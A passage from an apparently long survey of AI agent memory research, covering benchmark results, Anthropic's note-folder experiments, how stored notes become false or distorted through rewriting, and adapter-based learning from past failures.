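| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

Keeping everything in context gave the highest gain of any system, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory. But Mem0 equalled plain context on GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than plain context on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the margins of error, from about 3 to 9 points, are too wide to settle either comparison. ACE was clearly worse value than plain context on the same model, with less than half the gain at more than three times the cost.

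Agents often formed a belief early and kept it after feedback showed it was wrong. In the disease studies, every system seems to have followed misleading correlations, and none learned much. A note can make this worse by making a guess look like an established fact, while the original attempt at least shows how little evidence there was for it. The one advantage of notes was in carrying knowledge across a change in the task. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did this better than any other system, though it was slower to adapt to what was new.

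Plain context works here because each task has only tens of problems. An error record covering thousands of conversations would not fit in a context window. Still, the benchmark shows that summarising experience can lose more in detail than it gains in clarity, which is a reason to keep the original attempts where the agent can check them.

Another test of the same ability, the Continual Learning Exam, reports a median gain of 5.3 points, and its best system clears 47.7% of the levels. The gain is the relevant figure for memory, since a capable system could clear many levels without learning from earlier ones.

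### What agents save without instructions

An agent may also fail to save anything useful. Continual-ARC, a benchmark from November 2026, gives agents a stream of small grid puzzles that return later with new inputs, so an agent can reuse a stored method but not a stored answer. According to *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, each wrong submission or requested demonstration carries a penalty of one unit, and each unsolved puzzle carries a penalty of 16. The researchers ran three agent programs with their usual memory features on the model GPT-6 Luna.

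One agent, hermes-agent, loaded its saved notes on almost all of the 175 occasions when a puzzle returned, but this saved no effort because the notes contained only general advice. Another agent never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. When the researchers told the agents to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, the memories saved 17% to 62% of the cost that learning could have avoided.

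Hermes-agent's notes mentioned the specific puzzle on 46 of the returns. The agent solved 52% of those, compared with 81% of the other 129, and used nearly twice as much of its budget. The specific notes may have done harm, or the agent may have written more about the puzzles it found hardest. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the same puzzles again without those notes.

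Agents can also fail to read useful notes. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent program in the same benchmark that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose which six memory entries to load before seeing the task. The right rule was among the six only 40 of the 154 times that a puzzle returned and had a stored rule. A note about a failure mode would be just as hard to select in advance.

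### Anthropic's study of memory across sessions

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) is the most direct test of lessons that pass from one session to another. It uses the database task from Continual Learning Bench, but each question starts a fresh session, and only a folder of notes carries over. After answering, the model is told the correct answer and can write a note for later questions.

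A summary on a forum for Korean programmers, 박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, gives the average rewards:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |

If the highest possible reward is 1, the two newest models closed about 53% of the gap between their starting scores and the maximum, while Opus 5 closed roughly 60%. The newest models therefore finished slightly higher because they started higher, not because they used memory better.

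This is consistent with the finding that plain context beats memory systems. Anthropic compared a folder of notes with no memory at all, whereas the benchmark compared notes with a complete history. A complete history may work better than the folder, but in a fresh session the model has only the folder.

The models differed most in how they tested their own guesses. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the study, describes a progression from older models to newer ones:

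| Model | What its notes contained |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Scattered files of guesses about what had gone wrong, none of them tested |
| Opus 4.7 | One reference document that marked some facts as checked and others as unconfirmed |
| Sonnet 5 | Answers marked "confirmed" after grading, and corrections after wrong answers |
| Opus 5 | Rules with the evidence for each, earlier answers, and explicit warnings about pitfalls |

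Opus 5 was the first model to record a failure, propose a cause, test it, and turn the result into a rule for later questions. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also did this. Sonnet 4.6 left out the test, which is the step that makes a lesson trustworthy. For example, a model that gets a question about electronics prices wrong might guess that the prices are in cents. A quick query can confirm this, and the note can then state the rule and how the model knows it.

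The researchers also varied the instructions. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 clearly improved when told only that a memory folder was available. The researchers then added specific rules one at a time and measured how much of the improvement remained. With a rule to record only failures, both models lost most of the improvement. 机器之心 concludes that a strong model should decide for itself what to keep.

The puzzle benchmark suggests a narrower conclusion, because a specific instruction there made a worthless memory useful. An instruction to save a working program directed the agents to something they could reuse, whereas an instruction to record only failures directed the Claude models to leave such things out.

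### Consolidation and the missing mountain

A model writes a note before it is clear what information will be needed later, and sometimes before it is clear whether the note is true. Consolidation lets the model go back and compare its notes with the transcripts again.

The study's main example comes from the video game *Pokémon Red*, which Claude played with a folder of notes. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but wrote down that the building was east of the mountain when it was west. On leaving the building, Claude concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and recorded that part of the journey as finished.

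According to 机器之心, Claude then fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it decided it had walked too far west and kept the false note. The researchers continued the game from there in two ways. In one, they left the false note in place. Claude fell back to the earlier road three times, tried to give up, and retreated to the previous city. It never reached the next one, Cerulean City. In the other, they first ran consolidation on the folder. Claude found the conflict between the note and the transcripts and rewrote the note. It then walked straight back to the mountain and reached Cerulean City.

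The example shows how one false entry can spoil everything after it, but it is a single case, and the published accounts don't report how often consolidation finds or introduces errors. Finding the error also depended on the transcripts containing the right answer. If Claude had misread the screen in every session, the transcripts would have contained the same error as the note.

Another note from the game may be less reliable than it looks. The model Claude Fable 5 threw seven balls in a row at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, and all of them failed. It then changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded immediately, so it saved a rule to change the rhythm after three or more failures. Catches in the game are partly random, so a single success is weak evidence that the rhythm mattered. Counting catches with and without the change would show whether it helps, but the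 note includes no instruction to do so.

Anthropic also compared how much different models wrote. After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files in 225 folders and had won one of the game's badges. Fable 5 had nine files and an overview page, and had won four. Sonnet 3.7 saved a file for every battle, item and character it encountered, and most of these files soon went out of date. It once spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without moving in the game. Fable 5 saved plans and rules, and left out anything the screen already showed. But Fable 5 is a far more capable model, so it would probably have won more badges with either set of notes. Giving each model the other's folder would be a better test of the notes.

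Consolidation can also reorganise large amounts of material. In another experiment, Opus 5 agents read through about 350,000 documents from a software company and wrote linked pages about them. A model using only those pages met 13% of the scoring criteria on 25 questions after two sessions, and 48% after 128 sessions. Searching the documents directly gave 53%, and combining search with the finished pages gave 61%. On questions about company mergers that mostly required several documents, the pages raised the score from 73% to 87%, but they gave no clear advantage when the answer was in one searchable file. In one case the pages were 1.77 times as long as the documents they summarised.

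Kumar (2026), writing for the company Hatchery in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that letting an agent search its own logs gives the best results on the major memory benchmarks, and that consolidation adds nothing when the model is strong. The coding agents that theahura described got no such benefit from searching old transcripts, but they also had detailed documentation to read, whereas an agent with only its logs has to get everything from them.

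### Why failures can teach the most and still be a poor thing to store alone

In a November 2026 study of evidence-linked memory, which ties notes to the evidence behind them, an agent learned more from failed runs than from successful ones. This seems to conflict with the loss that Anthropic measured. Failed runs also caused the most regressions, which are tasks the agent got right before it had the notes and wrong with them.

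The results are compatible because they answer different questions. The evidence-linked study concerns how much a failed run teaches compared with a successful one. Anthropic's rule removed the notes on successes altogether, and an agent may have many more of those. Suppose an agent has ten successful runs and two failed ones, with these invented effects on later tasks:

| Source of the notes | Runs | Later tasks improved, per run | Later tasks made worse, per run | Total net effect |
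|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 10 | 3 | 1 | +20 |
| Failed runs | 2 | 10 | 6 | +8 |

Each failed run has a net benefit of four tasks, twice that of a successful run, though the two failed runs also cause 12 of the 22 regressions. An agent that records only failures keeps just 8 of the 28 net improvements, a loss of 71%. As the agent gets better, it has fewer failures to learn from, so it loses more of the benefit by recording only those.

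Notes from failures are likely to help or hurt more than notes from successes. A success often confirms what the agent would have done anyway, so a note about it changes little. A failure shows that the agent's usual approach is wrong somewhere, and correcting that can improve many later results. But while a success shows a complete path that works, a failure leaves the agent to guess which steps were wrong. If it blames the wrong step, it will avoid something that was working.

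Warnings also give less information than rules. In the database task, "electronics prices are in cents" gives the right unit, while "do not read electronics prices as dollars" only rules out a wrong one. A model often learns such facts while reaching a correct answer, and it may discard them if told to record only failures. This could account for much of the loss, because the task rewards using fewer queries.

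ReasoningBank's results are similar. Notes on successes accounted for 14 of the 20 additional shopping tasks it completed, and storing notes on failures as well improved the result. A sensible memory would therefore keep both kinds of notes, which an error record needs anyway to give an error rate. Such a memory would also mark a lesson from failure as provisional until the agent had tested the supposed cause. M2Note's exceptions similarly limit where a remedy can do harm.

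### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the self

Most of what these agents learned was about their environment. Facts such as the location of the Pokémon Center or the units of a price column would remain true and equally useful if another model took over. Continual Learning Bench favours such knowledge by design, because its tasks depend on hidden facts about a particular environment. A high gain therefore shows that an agent learned those facts, but provides very little evidence about whether it learned anything about its own errors.

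Lesson notes are harder to classify. "Count days with a calculator" is good advice for any model, but only a model that miscounts days needs it. For such notes, asking whether another model would benefit is more informative than asking whether the note would still be true. One strategy in ReasoningBank began as advice to look for navigation links and later included rechecking identifiers to avoid simple mistakes. The advice about links describes websites, but the advice to recheck identifiers may reflect a habit of the model that wrote it, or may simply be sound practice.

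An experiment could separate knowledge of the task from a model's knowledge about itself by having several models attempt the same tasks, write notes, and exchange them. If a model did equally well with its own notes and another model's, the notes would contain knowledge of the task. If it did better with its own, and the notes were equally well written, that would suggest they also contained knowledge about itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that models mostly share strengths and weaknesses, which suggests that this extra benefit would be small for broad subjects such as law. It could be larger for habits in using tools and memory, where models from the same company differ a great deal.

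In Anthropic's study, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes first less than half the time, and it tended not to test its explanations for wrong answers. The researchers added an instruction to read the notes before answering and test each guess explicitly, and 机器之心 reports that the model's score nearly doubled. Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times in ten without being told to, so it had little need for the instruction. The instruction was useful because it addressed a weakness particular to Sonnet 4.6. The model had not found and recorded that weakness itself. People found it by comparing the model's behaviour across many sessions, which could not have been done from within a single session.

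## How stored lessons go wrong over time

The experiments above mostly tested notes over a single run of tasks. When an agent keeps notes for months, a false note can cause errors for longer, and notes that were true when written can become false. Researchers have studied how notes fail by planting errors in an agent's memory or by tracing existing errors to their source.

### Notes that are wrong from the start

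ReasoningBank, the lesson-writing system described earlier, has a model judge each attempt without an answer key. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tests it with newer models on WebArena's website tasks and compares the judge's labels with the benchmark's own checks. Of the attempts that the judge labelled as successes on the 187 shopping tasks, 52.9% had failed with Gemini 3 Flash and 59.5% with GPT-5.4-mini.

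| Model | Judge's label | Attempts | Share that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Success | 96 | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Failure | 91 | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Success | 67 | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Failure | 120 | 18.4% |

With Gemini, the label carried almost no information. These figures imply that the judge was right about 53% of the time, while labelling every attempt a failure would have been right about 55% of the time. About half of the shopping strategies that ReasoningBank drew from attempts labelled successes came from attempts that had failed. The judge's accuracy was well below the 70% to 90% range, within which Ouyang and colleagues had found that accuracy had little effect on the agent's success.

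Hajimiri and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the limited information the judge receives. It is given the agent's reasoning and final answer, and sometimes the last web page, but not the earlier pages. For example, if an agent has to add up a year of orders but reads only the first page of the order history, the judge receives a plausible total and no sign that there was a second page. A more capable judge given the same information would still lack that evidence.

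A model that grades its own work can also record wrong answers as correct, because it checks each answer with the same beliefs that produced it. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 date questions wrong. Ten of these errors are slips, and the other 15 come from a habit of counting both the first day and the last. On rereading, it might catch eight of the slips but none of the other 15, since the count looks right to it. The record would then show 92% accuracy instead of 75%, and it would list only slips as errors and mark all 15 miscounts as correct.

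A test can also check the wrong thing. Another system in the study, ASI, saves short programs for reuse. To test a new program, the agent runs it as the first action of a task, and the program passes if the agent completes the task. But if the program fails, the agent can still complete the task without it. On shopping tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the program failed immediately in 72% of tests, yet it still passed more than half of those tests.

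It is less clear how much these false entries hurt. With Gemini, ReasoningBank did no better on shopping tasks than a plain agent with no memory and the same number of steps (45.5% against 45.8%). But the two agents used different prompts and settings, and no version of ReasoningBank had correct labels for comparison.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) planted false notes in a model's memory. For 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, GPT-5.5 wrote matched pairs of notes, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule for the same kind of situation. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, completed 23% of the tasks without notes, 40% with the correct notes and 20% with the false ones. With the false notes, it completed about one fewer task than with no notes and about six fewer than with the correct ones. With only 30 tasks, the one-task difference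 could easily be due to chance.

The most direct remedy is to have something other than the agent grade its notes. In a separate test on WebShop, a simulated shop, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new note before the agent could store it. The success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, though they report no margin of error. A stronger model can still make some of the same mistakes as the agent. For questions about dates, a calendar program would be a better grader because it doesn't rely on the model's assumptions about how to count.

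### What links to the evidence can catch

A note can misdescribe what happened even when the grade is right. One safeguard is to link each note to the passages that support it, as in the evidence-linked memory mentioned earlier. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested how well such links work on 400 model-written notes about long conversations, 200 from each of two collections.

Two models independently assessed each note twice, first using only the passages that the note cited, then with up to 12 more passages retrieved from earlier in the conversation. A third model settled disagreements without knowing which model had given which assessment. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of the results.

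The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51.0% in the other. The wider search found support for about 60% of these notes, so rejecting every note with incomplete citations would discard many true ones. About 17% of the notes in the first collection and 21% in the second still lacked support. Some of these unsupported notes wrongly combined true facts. For example, a user named Tim was learning the violin and had played the piano for about four months, but according to the note, he had been learning the violin for four months. The cited passages seemed to support this, and only the wider history showed the mistake.

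Liu and Zhao then had three models decide which notes to admit to memory. The models admitted 59% to 90% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the evidence it received. They often accepted false claims when each part was plausible. In a controlled version, one model accepted 65% to 88% of false combinations when the history contained their separate parts, but at most about 10% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced those parts.

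More thorough checking led two of the three models to make the opposite error, rejecting supported notes. When the researchers added four true statements for the checker to confirm alongside a supported note, one model's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and another's from 97.4% to 35.5%. The third model's rate barely changed.

Software can check some claims in an error record without asking a model whether the evidence supports them. For example, if the note "wrong on 8 of 33 date questions" links to the 33 graded answers, software can recount the errors. A claim about the cause, such as "because it counts the first day", still needs judgment.

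### Dates and doubts that change in rewriting

Each time a memory system consolidates its notes, it may distort them. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated rewriting and measured changes in the recorded time of an event and in its status, such as a plan becoming an accomplished fact or a doubtful claim becoming certain.

| Model that wrote the notes | Change | When first written | By round 4 of rewriting |
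|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the study had no control group of unrewritten notes, and both the notes and the writing settings varied between rounds. Repeated rewriting is still risky because even a low error rate compounds. If each round introduced errors into 5% of the notes that were still accurate, more than half of all the notes would be wrong after 14 rounds, or two weeks of nightly consolidation.

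Rewriting a note about a model's errors tends to change details that are essential to its accuracy. The note might begin as "Wrong on 3 of 4 questions about days between dates in June, possibly because the calculator was off." One rewrite could shorten it to "Often wrong on date questions when the calculator is off", and the next to "Unreliable at dates." The final version omits the small sample, the month and the doubt about the cause.

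Liu and Zhao measured the harm from an altered note by changing a single entry in the text given to a model and keeping everything else the same. Replacing a correct note with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points across three models. Removing a correct note raised it by 93 to 99 points on questions that could be answered only from that note. The effects are this large because the researchers chose questions that depended on the altered or missing fact. Deleting every doubtful note isn't a safe answer to distortion, because losing a correct note can do as much harm as distorting it.

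A better remedy is to keep the original evidence and write each new summary from it rather than from the previous summary. The consolidation that corrected Claude's false note about Mt. Moon worked because the transcripts were still available. For an error record, the software can leave the outcome log unchanged and recalculate the summary from it.

### Errors that return through behaviour

Even the original transcripts can preserve an error. If an agent in a simulated home has a mistaken note that the microwave is usually in a cupboard, it will search the cupboards first. A model that later reads the transcripts may write the same advice because they show an agent searching cupboards. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Deleting the first note doesn't remove the transcripts it influenced or any later notes based on them.

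One study looked for signs that harmful notes lead to more harmful notes by recording which stored notes were in the agent's context window during each attempt and which new notes came from that attempt. It flagged a note as harmful if tasks that used it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, new notes descended from flagged ones were flagged more often than other new notes, and the gap reached 55 percentage points in one setting.

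This association doesn't prove that errors in old notes cause errors in new ones. Difficult tasks could lead the model both to retrieve the same old notes and to write bad new ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't report how many notes were in each group.

A controlled comparison of two versions of an agent provides better evidence against keeping such notes. Both versions stored their past attempts and outcomes, retrieved similar ones for a new task, and could write guidance from them. One version discarded the guidance after the task, and the other stored it for later use. The table shows their success on new tasks after ten rounds, along with that of a basic agent with no memory.

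| Model and tasks | No memory | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3% | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance removed all or nearly all of memory's benefit for Llama, but much less of it for Qwen. The comparison can't show how much of the damage came from reproduction, because a stored note can also mislead the agent directly each time it reads it. Screening the notes didn't solve the problem. When the researchers permanently added GPT-5.5-approved notes to the version that normally discards guidance, success on WebShop fell from 56% to 44%.

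An error record could use the same approach. The software would keep the graded answers, prepare a warning when a date question arrives, and delete it afterwards. The warning could still influence the logged answer, but it would not itself become evidence for the next warning. However, the model would have to work out any useful general lesson again each time.

### Notes that outlast the facts

An unaltered note can become wrong because the world has changed. In a test called TEPA, an append-only memory, which adds new entries without replacing old ones, scored 0.21 after the facts changed. Having no memory scored 0.31, so keeping the old entries lowered the score.

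A model can find the latest entry and still answer incorrectly. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which the prompt contained all the necessary evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and judges from two model families agreed that it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts in 16 of those failures.

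They then built a test of 234 long conversations in which facts and decisions change. In one example, a project team decides how many outside workers it needs based on the number of texts to label. When that number changes, the staffing decision may be out of date too, even though nobody mentions it again. The test records whether a model gives the current answer, the outdated one or some other wrong answer. It also includes cases where the original answer still holds, to catch systems that discard information too readily.

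Their remedy marks an entry as superseded when a later one replaces it, and stops showing the old entry to the model. The software also follows recorded links to every entry that depended on the old one and flags those for rechecking. With DeepSeek, accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative, so the model still got most questions wrong. They also added the marking to six other memory and retrieval systems. Accuracy rose by 15 to 32 points more than in a control that matched the length and cost of the added material, which suggests that the marking itself helped.

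In an error record, a link from each warning to the model version behind it would let an update flag the warning for rechecking.

Wang and colleagues also tested expiry, the gradual discounting of old results. The agent that discarded its guidance kept a log of which kinds of guidance had worked, and each entry counted half as much after about 350 newer ones. On household tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96.0% of the time with this setting and 88.7% without expiry. When entries expired faster, it succeeded 87.3% of the time, and at the fastest setting, 90.0%. This uneven pattern suggests that chance affected the results, so the experiment is weak evidence for any particular rate.

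### Notes applied where they do not belong

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied a fault that can occur even when a note is true and up to date. In one example, an agent has a note that its user skims novels. Later, while merging a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one, although the user's reading habits have no bearing on that choice.

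The researchers wrote 105 such scenarios, in fields including finance and healthcare. They ran each one with no memories about the user's habits, with neutral memories such as ordinary events in the user's life, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. They then counted how often important tool settings became worse than they were without memories. Across the eight models, neutral memories worsened 5% to 12% of these settings, and memories that showed a trait worsened 38% to 83%.

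The scenarios are a worst case, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote each one to produce the largest effect on GPT-5.2. Some also repeated words from the tool's settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove these matches, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. In a test that varied the share of biased memories, a small share produced nearly the full effect.

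To check real software, they scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. They produced the fault in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools.

The memories in this study were harmless facts about a user, not malicious text or notes about the model's errors. We can only infer that a note such as "be careful, you are often wrong" might spread in a similar way and make a model hesitate on questions it handles well. The study does suggest storing a note together with its conditions, because the three common memory systems that Dabas and colleagues used often removed the personal context and stored a preference as a general instruction.

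Loading the warning about dates only for date questions would limit the problem but not eliminate it, because in the study neither relevance filters nor added instructions fully prevented it.

### Whether a model can find the fault in its own record

If a model could recognise its false notes, it could repair them without outside help. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemDoctor*, using an assistant that remembers conversations and images. They picked questions that the assistant answered correctly, planted one fault in the records behind each answer, and let the rest of the conversation proceed. When the fault was a change to the records themselves, they also ran a control with only a neutral edit, such as reordering sentences, so that differences between the two runs would reflect the fault.

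| Planted fault | Cases | Wrong answers | Wrong answers in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed fact left out | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| A wrong value | 133 | 45% | 2% |
| A wrong value, with no other source for the fact | 75 | 71% | 3% |
| A wrong value, with another source for the fact | 58 | 12% | 2% |
| Two misleading records placed first | 320 | 8% | 8% |

The third and fourth rows split up the cases in the second. A second source prevented most of the harm, which is another reason to keep the original evidence. In the last row, the control placed two less similar records first, and the misleading ones did no additional harm.

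When a wrong stored value led to a wrong answer, the assistant quoted it as evidence 97% of the time, so the answer looked well supported. Later updates corrected some wrong values, but 80% were still there at the end of the conversation.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the assistant to diagnose 247 wrong answers caused by planted faults. It had to decide whether each fault arose when it wrote, updated or retrieved a record, or when it used the record to answer. In the first round, it wasn't told whether its answer was right, and it found nothing wrong in about a third of the cases. For planted wrong values, the share was two thirds.

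From the second round on, the researchers told the model that its previous answers were wrong, without giving the correct answer. Within five rounds, it had named the right stage in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%.

The 67% is generous, since the assistant got credit for naming the right stage in any round and had only four stages to choose from. In rounds two to four, about 60% of its diagnoses were that the final step of answering was at fault, and the writing of the record became its most common diagnosis only in round five. It could also correct an answer without finding the fault. For wrong values, it recovered 67% of the answers but named the right stage in only 57% of cases. If the memory had carried over to later questions, some of those false records could have misled the assistant again.

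Checking without feedback can still help a system that is often wrong. On 1,711 ordinary questions, a smaller model using the same method corrected 94 of its 467 wrong answers and spoiled 44 of its 1,244 right ones. At those rates, checking every answer corrects more answers than it spoils only if more than about 15% were wrong to begin with.

The assistant could tell from outcome feedback that something was wrong, even though its records gave no sign of it. Jiang and colleagues point out that comparing records and earlier versions with one another can't expose a false value that they all contain. They could all contain the same false belief about the model's own ability, too.

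### How a false note about ability could sustain itself

None of these experiments planted a note about the model's own weaknesses. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a note could stay in memory even with accurate grading.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions of every type, and it writes a warning about any type where it gets at least two of its first four answers wrong. For each type, the probability of this is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 5%. Across 30 types, the model will write about 1.6 false warnings on average. One of them might be "I am unreliable at dates", based on two right answers and two wrong ones.

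If the model then declines date questions, its recorded accuracy stays at 50% because of the selective-labels problem described earlier. Answering another 36 questions would probably have raised it to about 86%.

The model might instead keep answering but stop trusting its first answer. Suppose its first answers about dates are right 90% of the time, but it discards half of them for replacements that are right only 60% of the time. Its accuracy on dates falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. Following the warning would have made the model worse at dates than at other subjects, and an outside grader would correctly record this in the log.

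Deleting the warning might not end the problem, because the transcripts now contain many hesitant and incorrect answers about dates, which the next consolidation could turn into a new warning. Wang and colleagues propose this cycle, although their evidence for it is only an association. A link to the original evidence would show that the first warning was based on four answers, but the new one would be based on a much longer record of real mistakes.

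The developer could detect the problem by withholding the warning on a random half of date questions and grading both halves. In this example, the model would be right 90% of the time without the warning and 75% with it. With about 50 graded answers in each half, that gap would equal two standard errors. The developer should also log the answers given without the warning separately, because only they show how accurate the model is on dates without being told to doubt itself.

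## Training knowledge of past errors into the model's weights

A stored warning about date questions helps only if the software finds it and the model reads it and acts on it. Earlier sections described failures at each stage. Training could instead change the weights so that the model runs a calendar function whenever it has to count days. The warning would then not need to be retrieved or take up space in the context window, and every copy of the model would use the function in every conversation that required counting days.

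Nobody can open a model's weights and read what it has learned about dates, or delete that one item. A person can add an exception for loan contracts to a written note in a minute, but changing a trained habit takes new examples and another round of training, which is slow and expensive. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining a model on an expanded dataset as effective but impractical for frequent updates.

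### How new training damages old abilities

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a small set of new examples, which takes less compute than training a new one. But it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that improves its date arithmetic can also alter how it translates or writes code.

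A common way to limit the change is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds a small correction, so the output becomes Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together contain 160,000, or 0.6% as many. The pair is called an adapter, and software can attach or remove it without changing W.

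An adapter can still cause forgetting while it is attached. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) compares ways of teaching a model individual facts. Both LoRA and full fine-tuning made the model much worse at unrelated factual questions and school mathematics. Sparse memory fine-tuning replaces part of the model with a table of a million memory slots and updates only a few of them for each new fact. It did far less damage and taught the facts better.

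Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the method on a very small model and got a less favourable result. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 points, and two measures of older abilities stayed within about a point of their starting values. LoRA and full fine-tuning improved the exam score more but clearly changed both of the other measures, so avoiding forgetting in this test meant giving up some learning.

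### An adapter for each mistake

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, avoid permanent damage by keeping each lesson in its own adapter and attaching it only when a task seems to call for it. Their method, Self-Direction, works as follows:

1. The unmodified model attempts a task, and a grader reports whether it succeeded. After a failure, the model receives only a category, such as "wrong answer" or "out of steps", and not the right answer.
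2. The model rereads its attempt and writes up to 24 short examples, each pairing an instruction with a better response.
3. The software trains an adapter on these examples. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and training adjusts only B.
4. The software saves the adapter in a library with a description of the task, attaches it, and has the model try again.
5. If that attempt fails too, the software removes the adapter and gives the plain model a last try.

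When another task fails, the software compares that task's description with those in the library and can reuse an adapter instead of training a new one. For Qwen3.6-27B, the open model in the main experiments, an adapter takes up about 85 MB. Making one takes about eight minutes on a single H200 data-centre chip, and most of that time is spent writing the examples.

The researchers used GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require web searches, files and code, to compare this with written lessons. The plain model solved 64 on its first attempt, and the full method raised the total to 92. The total could not fall below 64 because the agent never retries a task it has already solved, so a fairer comparison is with the plain model given three attempts per task, which solved 82. The plain model needed up to six attempts per task to match the method's 92.

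With its reflections in the context window instead of its weights, the model solved about 17 fewer tasks in total than with the full method. The next table shows how often, with other forms of the lessons, the model solved a task it had previously failed.

| What the agent had after failing | Failed tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| An adapter for that failure, then a plain retry | 27.7% |
| A shared text file of lessons, Skills.md | 18.1% |
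| One adapter trained on all the failures together | 14.6% to 16.7%, depending on its size |
| The least similar adapter in the library | 9.6% |

The method's advantage over the text file may be smaller than it looks. The full method recovered 28 tasks, but seven of those came from the final plain retry, which used no adapter. The adapters recovered the other 21, or 20.8% of the 101 failures. If the agent with the text file had no extra retry, its 18.1% should be compared with that 20.8%.

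Self-Direction selects an adapter by the similarity of task descriptions, so, like ReasoningBank, it can miss a lesson about the same error in a different kind of task. Attaching the wrong adapter gave worse results than trying again. But a library limited to three adapters raised success on GAIA by 16.3 points, almost as much as the 17.0 points from a separate adapter for every failure. Three adapters can hardly contain specific lessons about a hundred failures, so much of the benefit may come from general habits, such as checking a source before answering.

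Lessons from easier GAIA questions helped with harder ones. With 28 adapters from the easiest level, the agent solved 44 of 86 questions at the next level, compared with 35 on its first attempts and 37 after a plain retry.

To see whether repairs last, the researchers retested the agent three times on 185 tasks it had failed, drawn from GAIA and two other benchmarks. It had up to two attempts each time.

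| | Plain retrying | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first occasion | 42 | 52 |
| Solved on all three occasions | 18 | 35 |

The adapters made success more consistent, but 150 of the 185 old mistakes still came back at least once or never went away. The adapters were compared with plain retrying, so the result doesn't show whether a written note would have lasted as well as they did.

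Self-Direction also depends on detecting the failure. In normal use, every new task goes first to the unmodified model, and the software searches the library only after a grader, a user or the model itself reports a mistake. If a user doesn't notice a wrong count of days, the software doesn't attach the adapter that would have corrected it. Attaching an adapter before the first attempt would solve this, but a badly chosen one could then make the model get wrong a task it would otherwise have got right.

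Adapters avoid some of the drawbacks of training. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, and the examples it was made from are readable text. The numbers in the adapter are not readable, however, and Kansal and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter works only with the model that produced it, whereas a text note can be used with another model. The method is designed to help the model complete more tasks, and the experiments don't measure whether its stated confidence becomes more accurate.

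### Google's sleep phase

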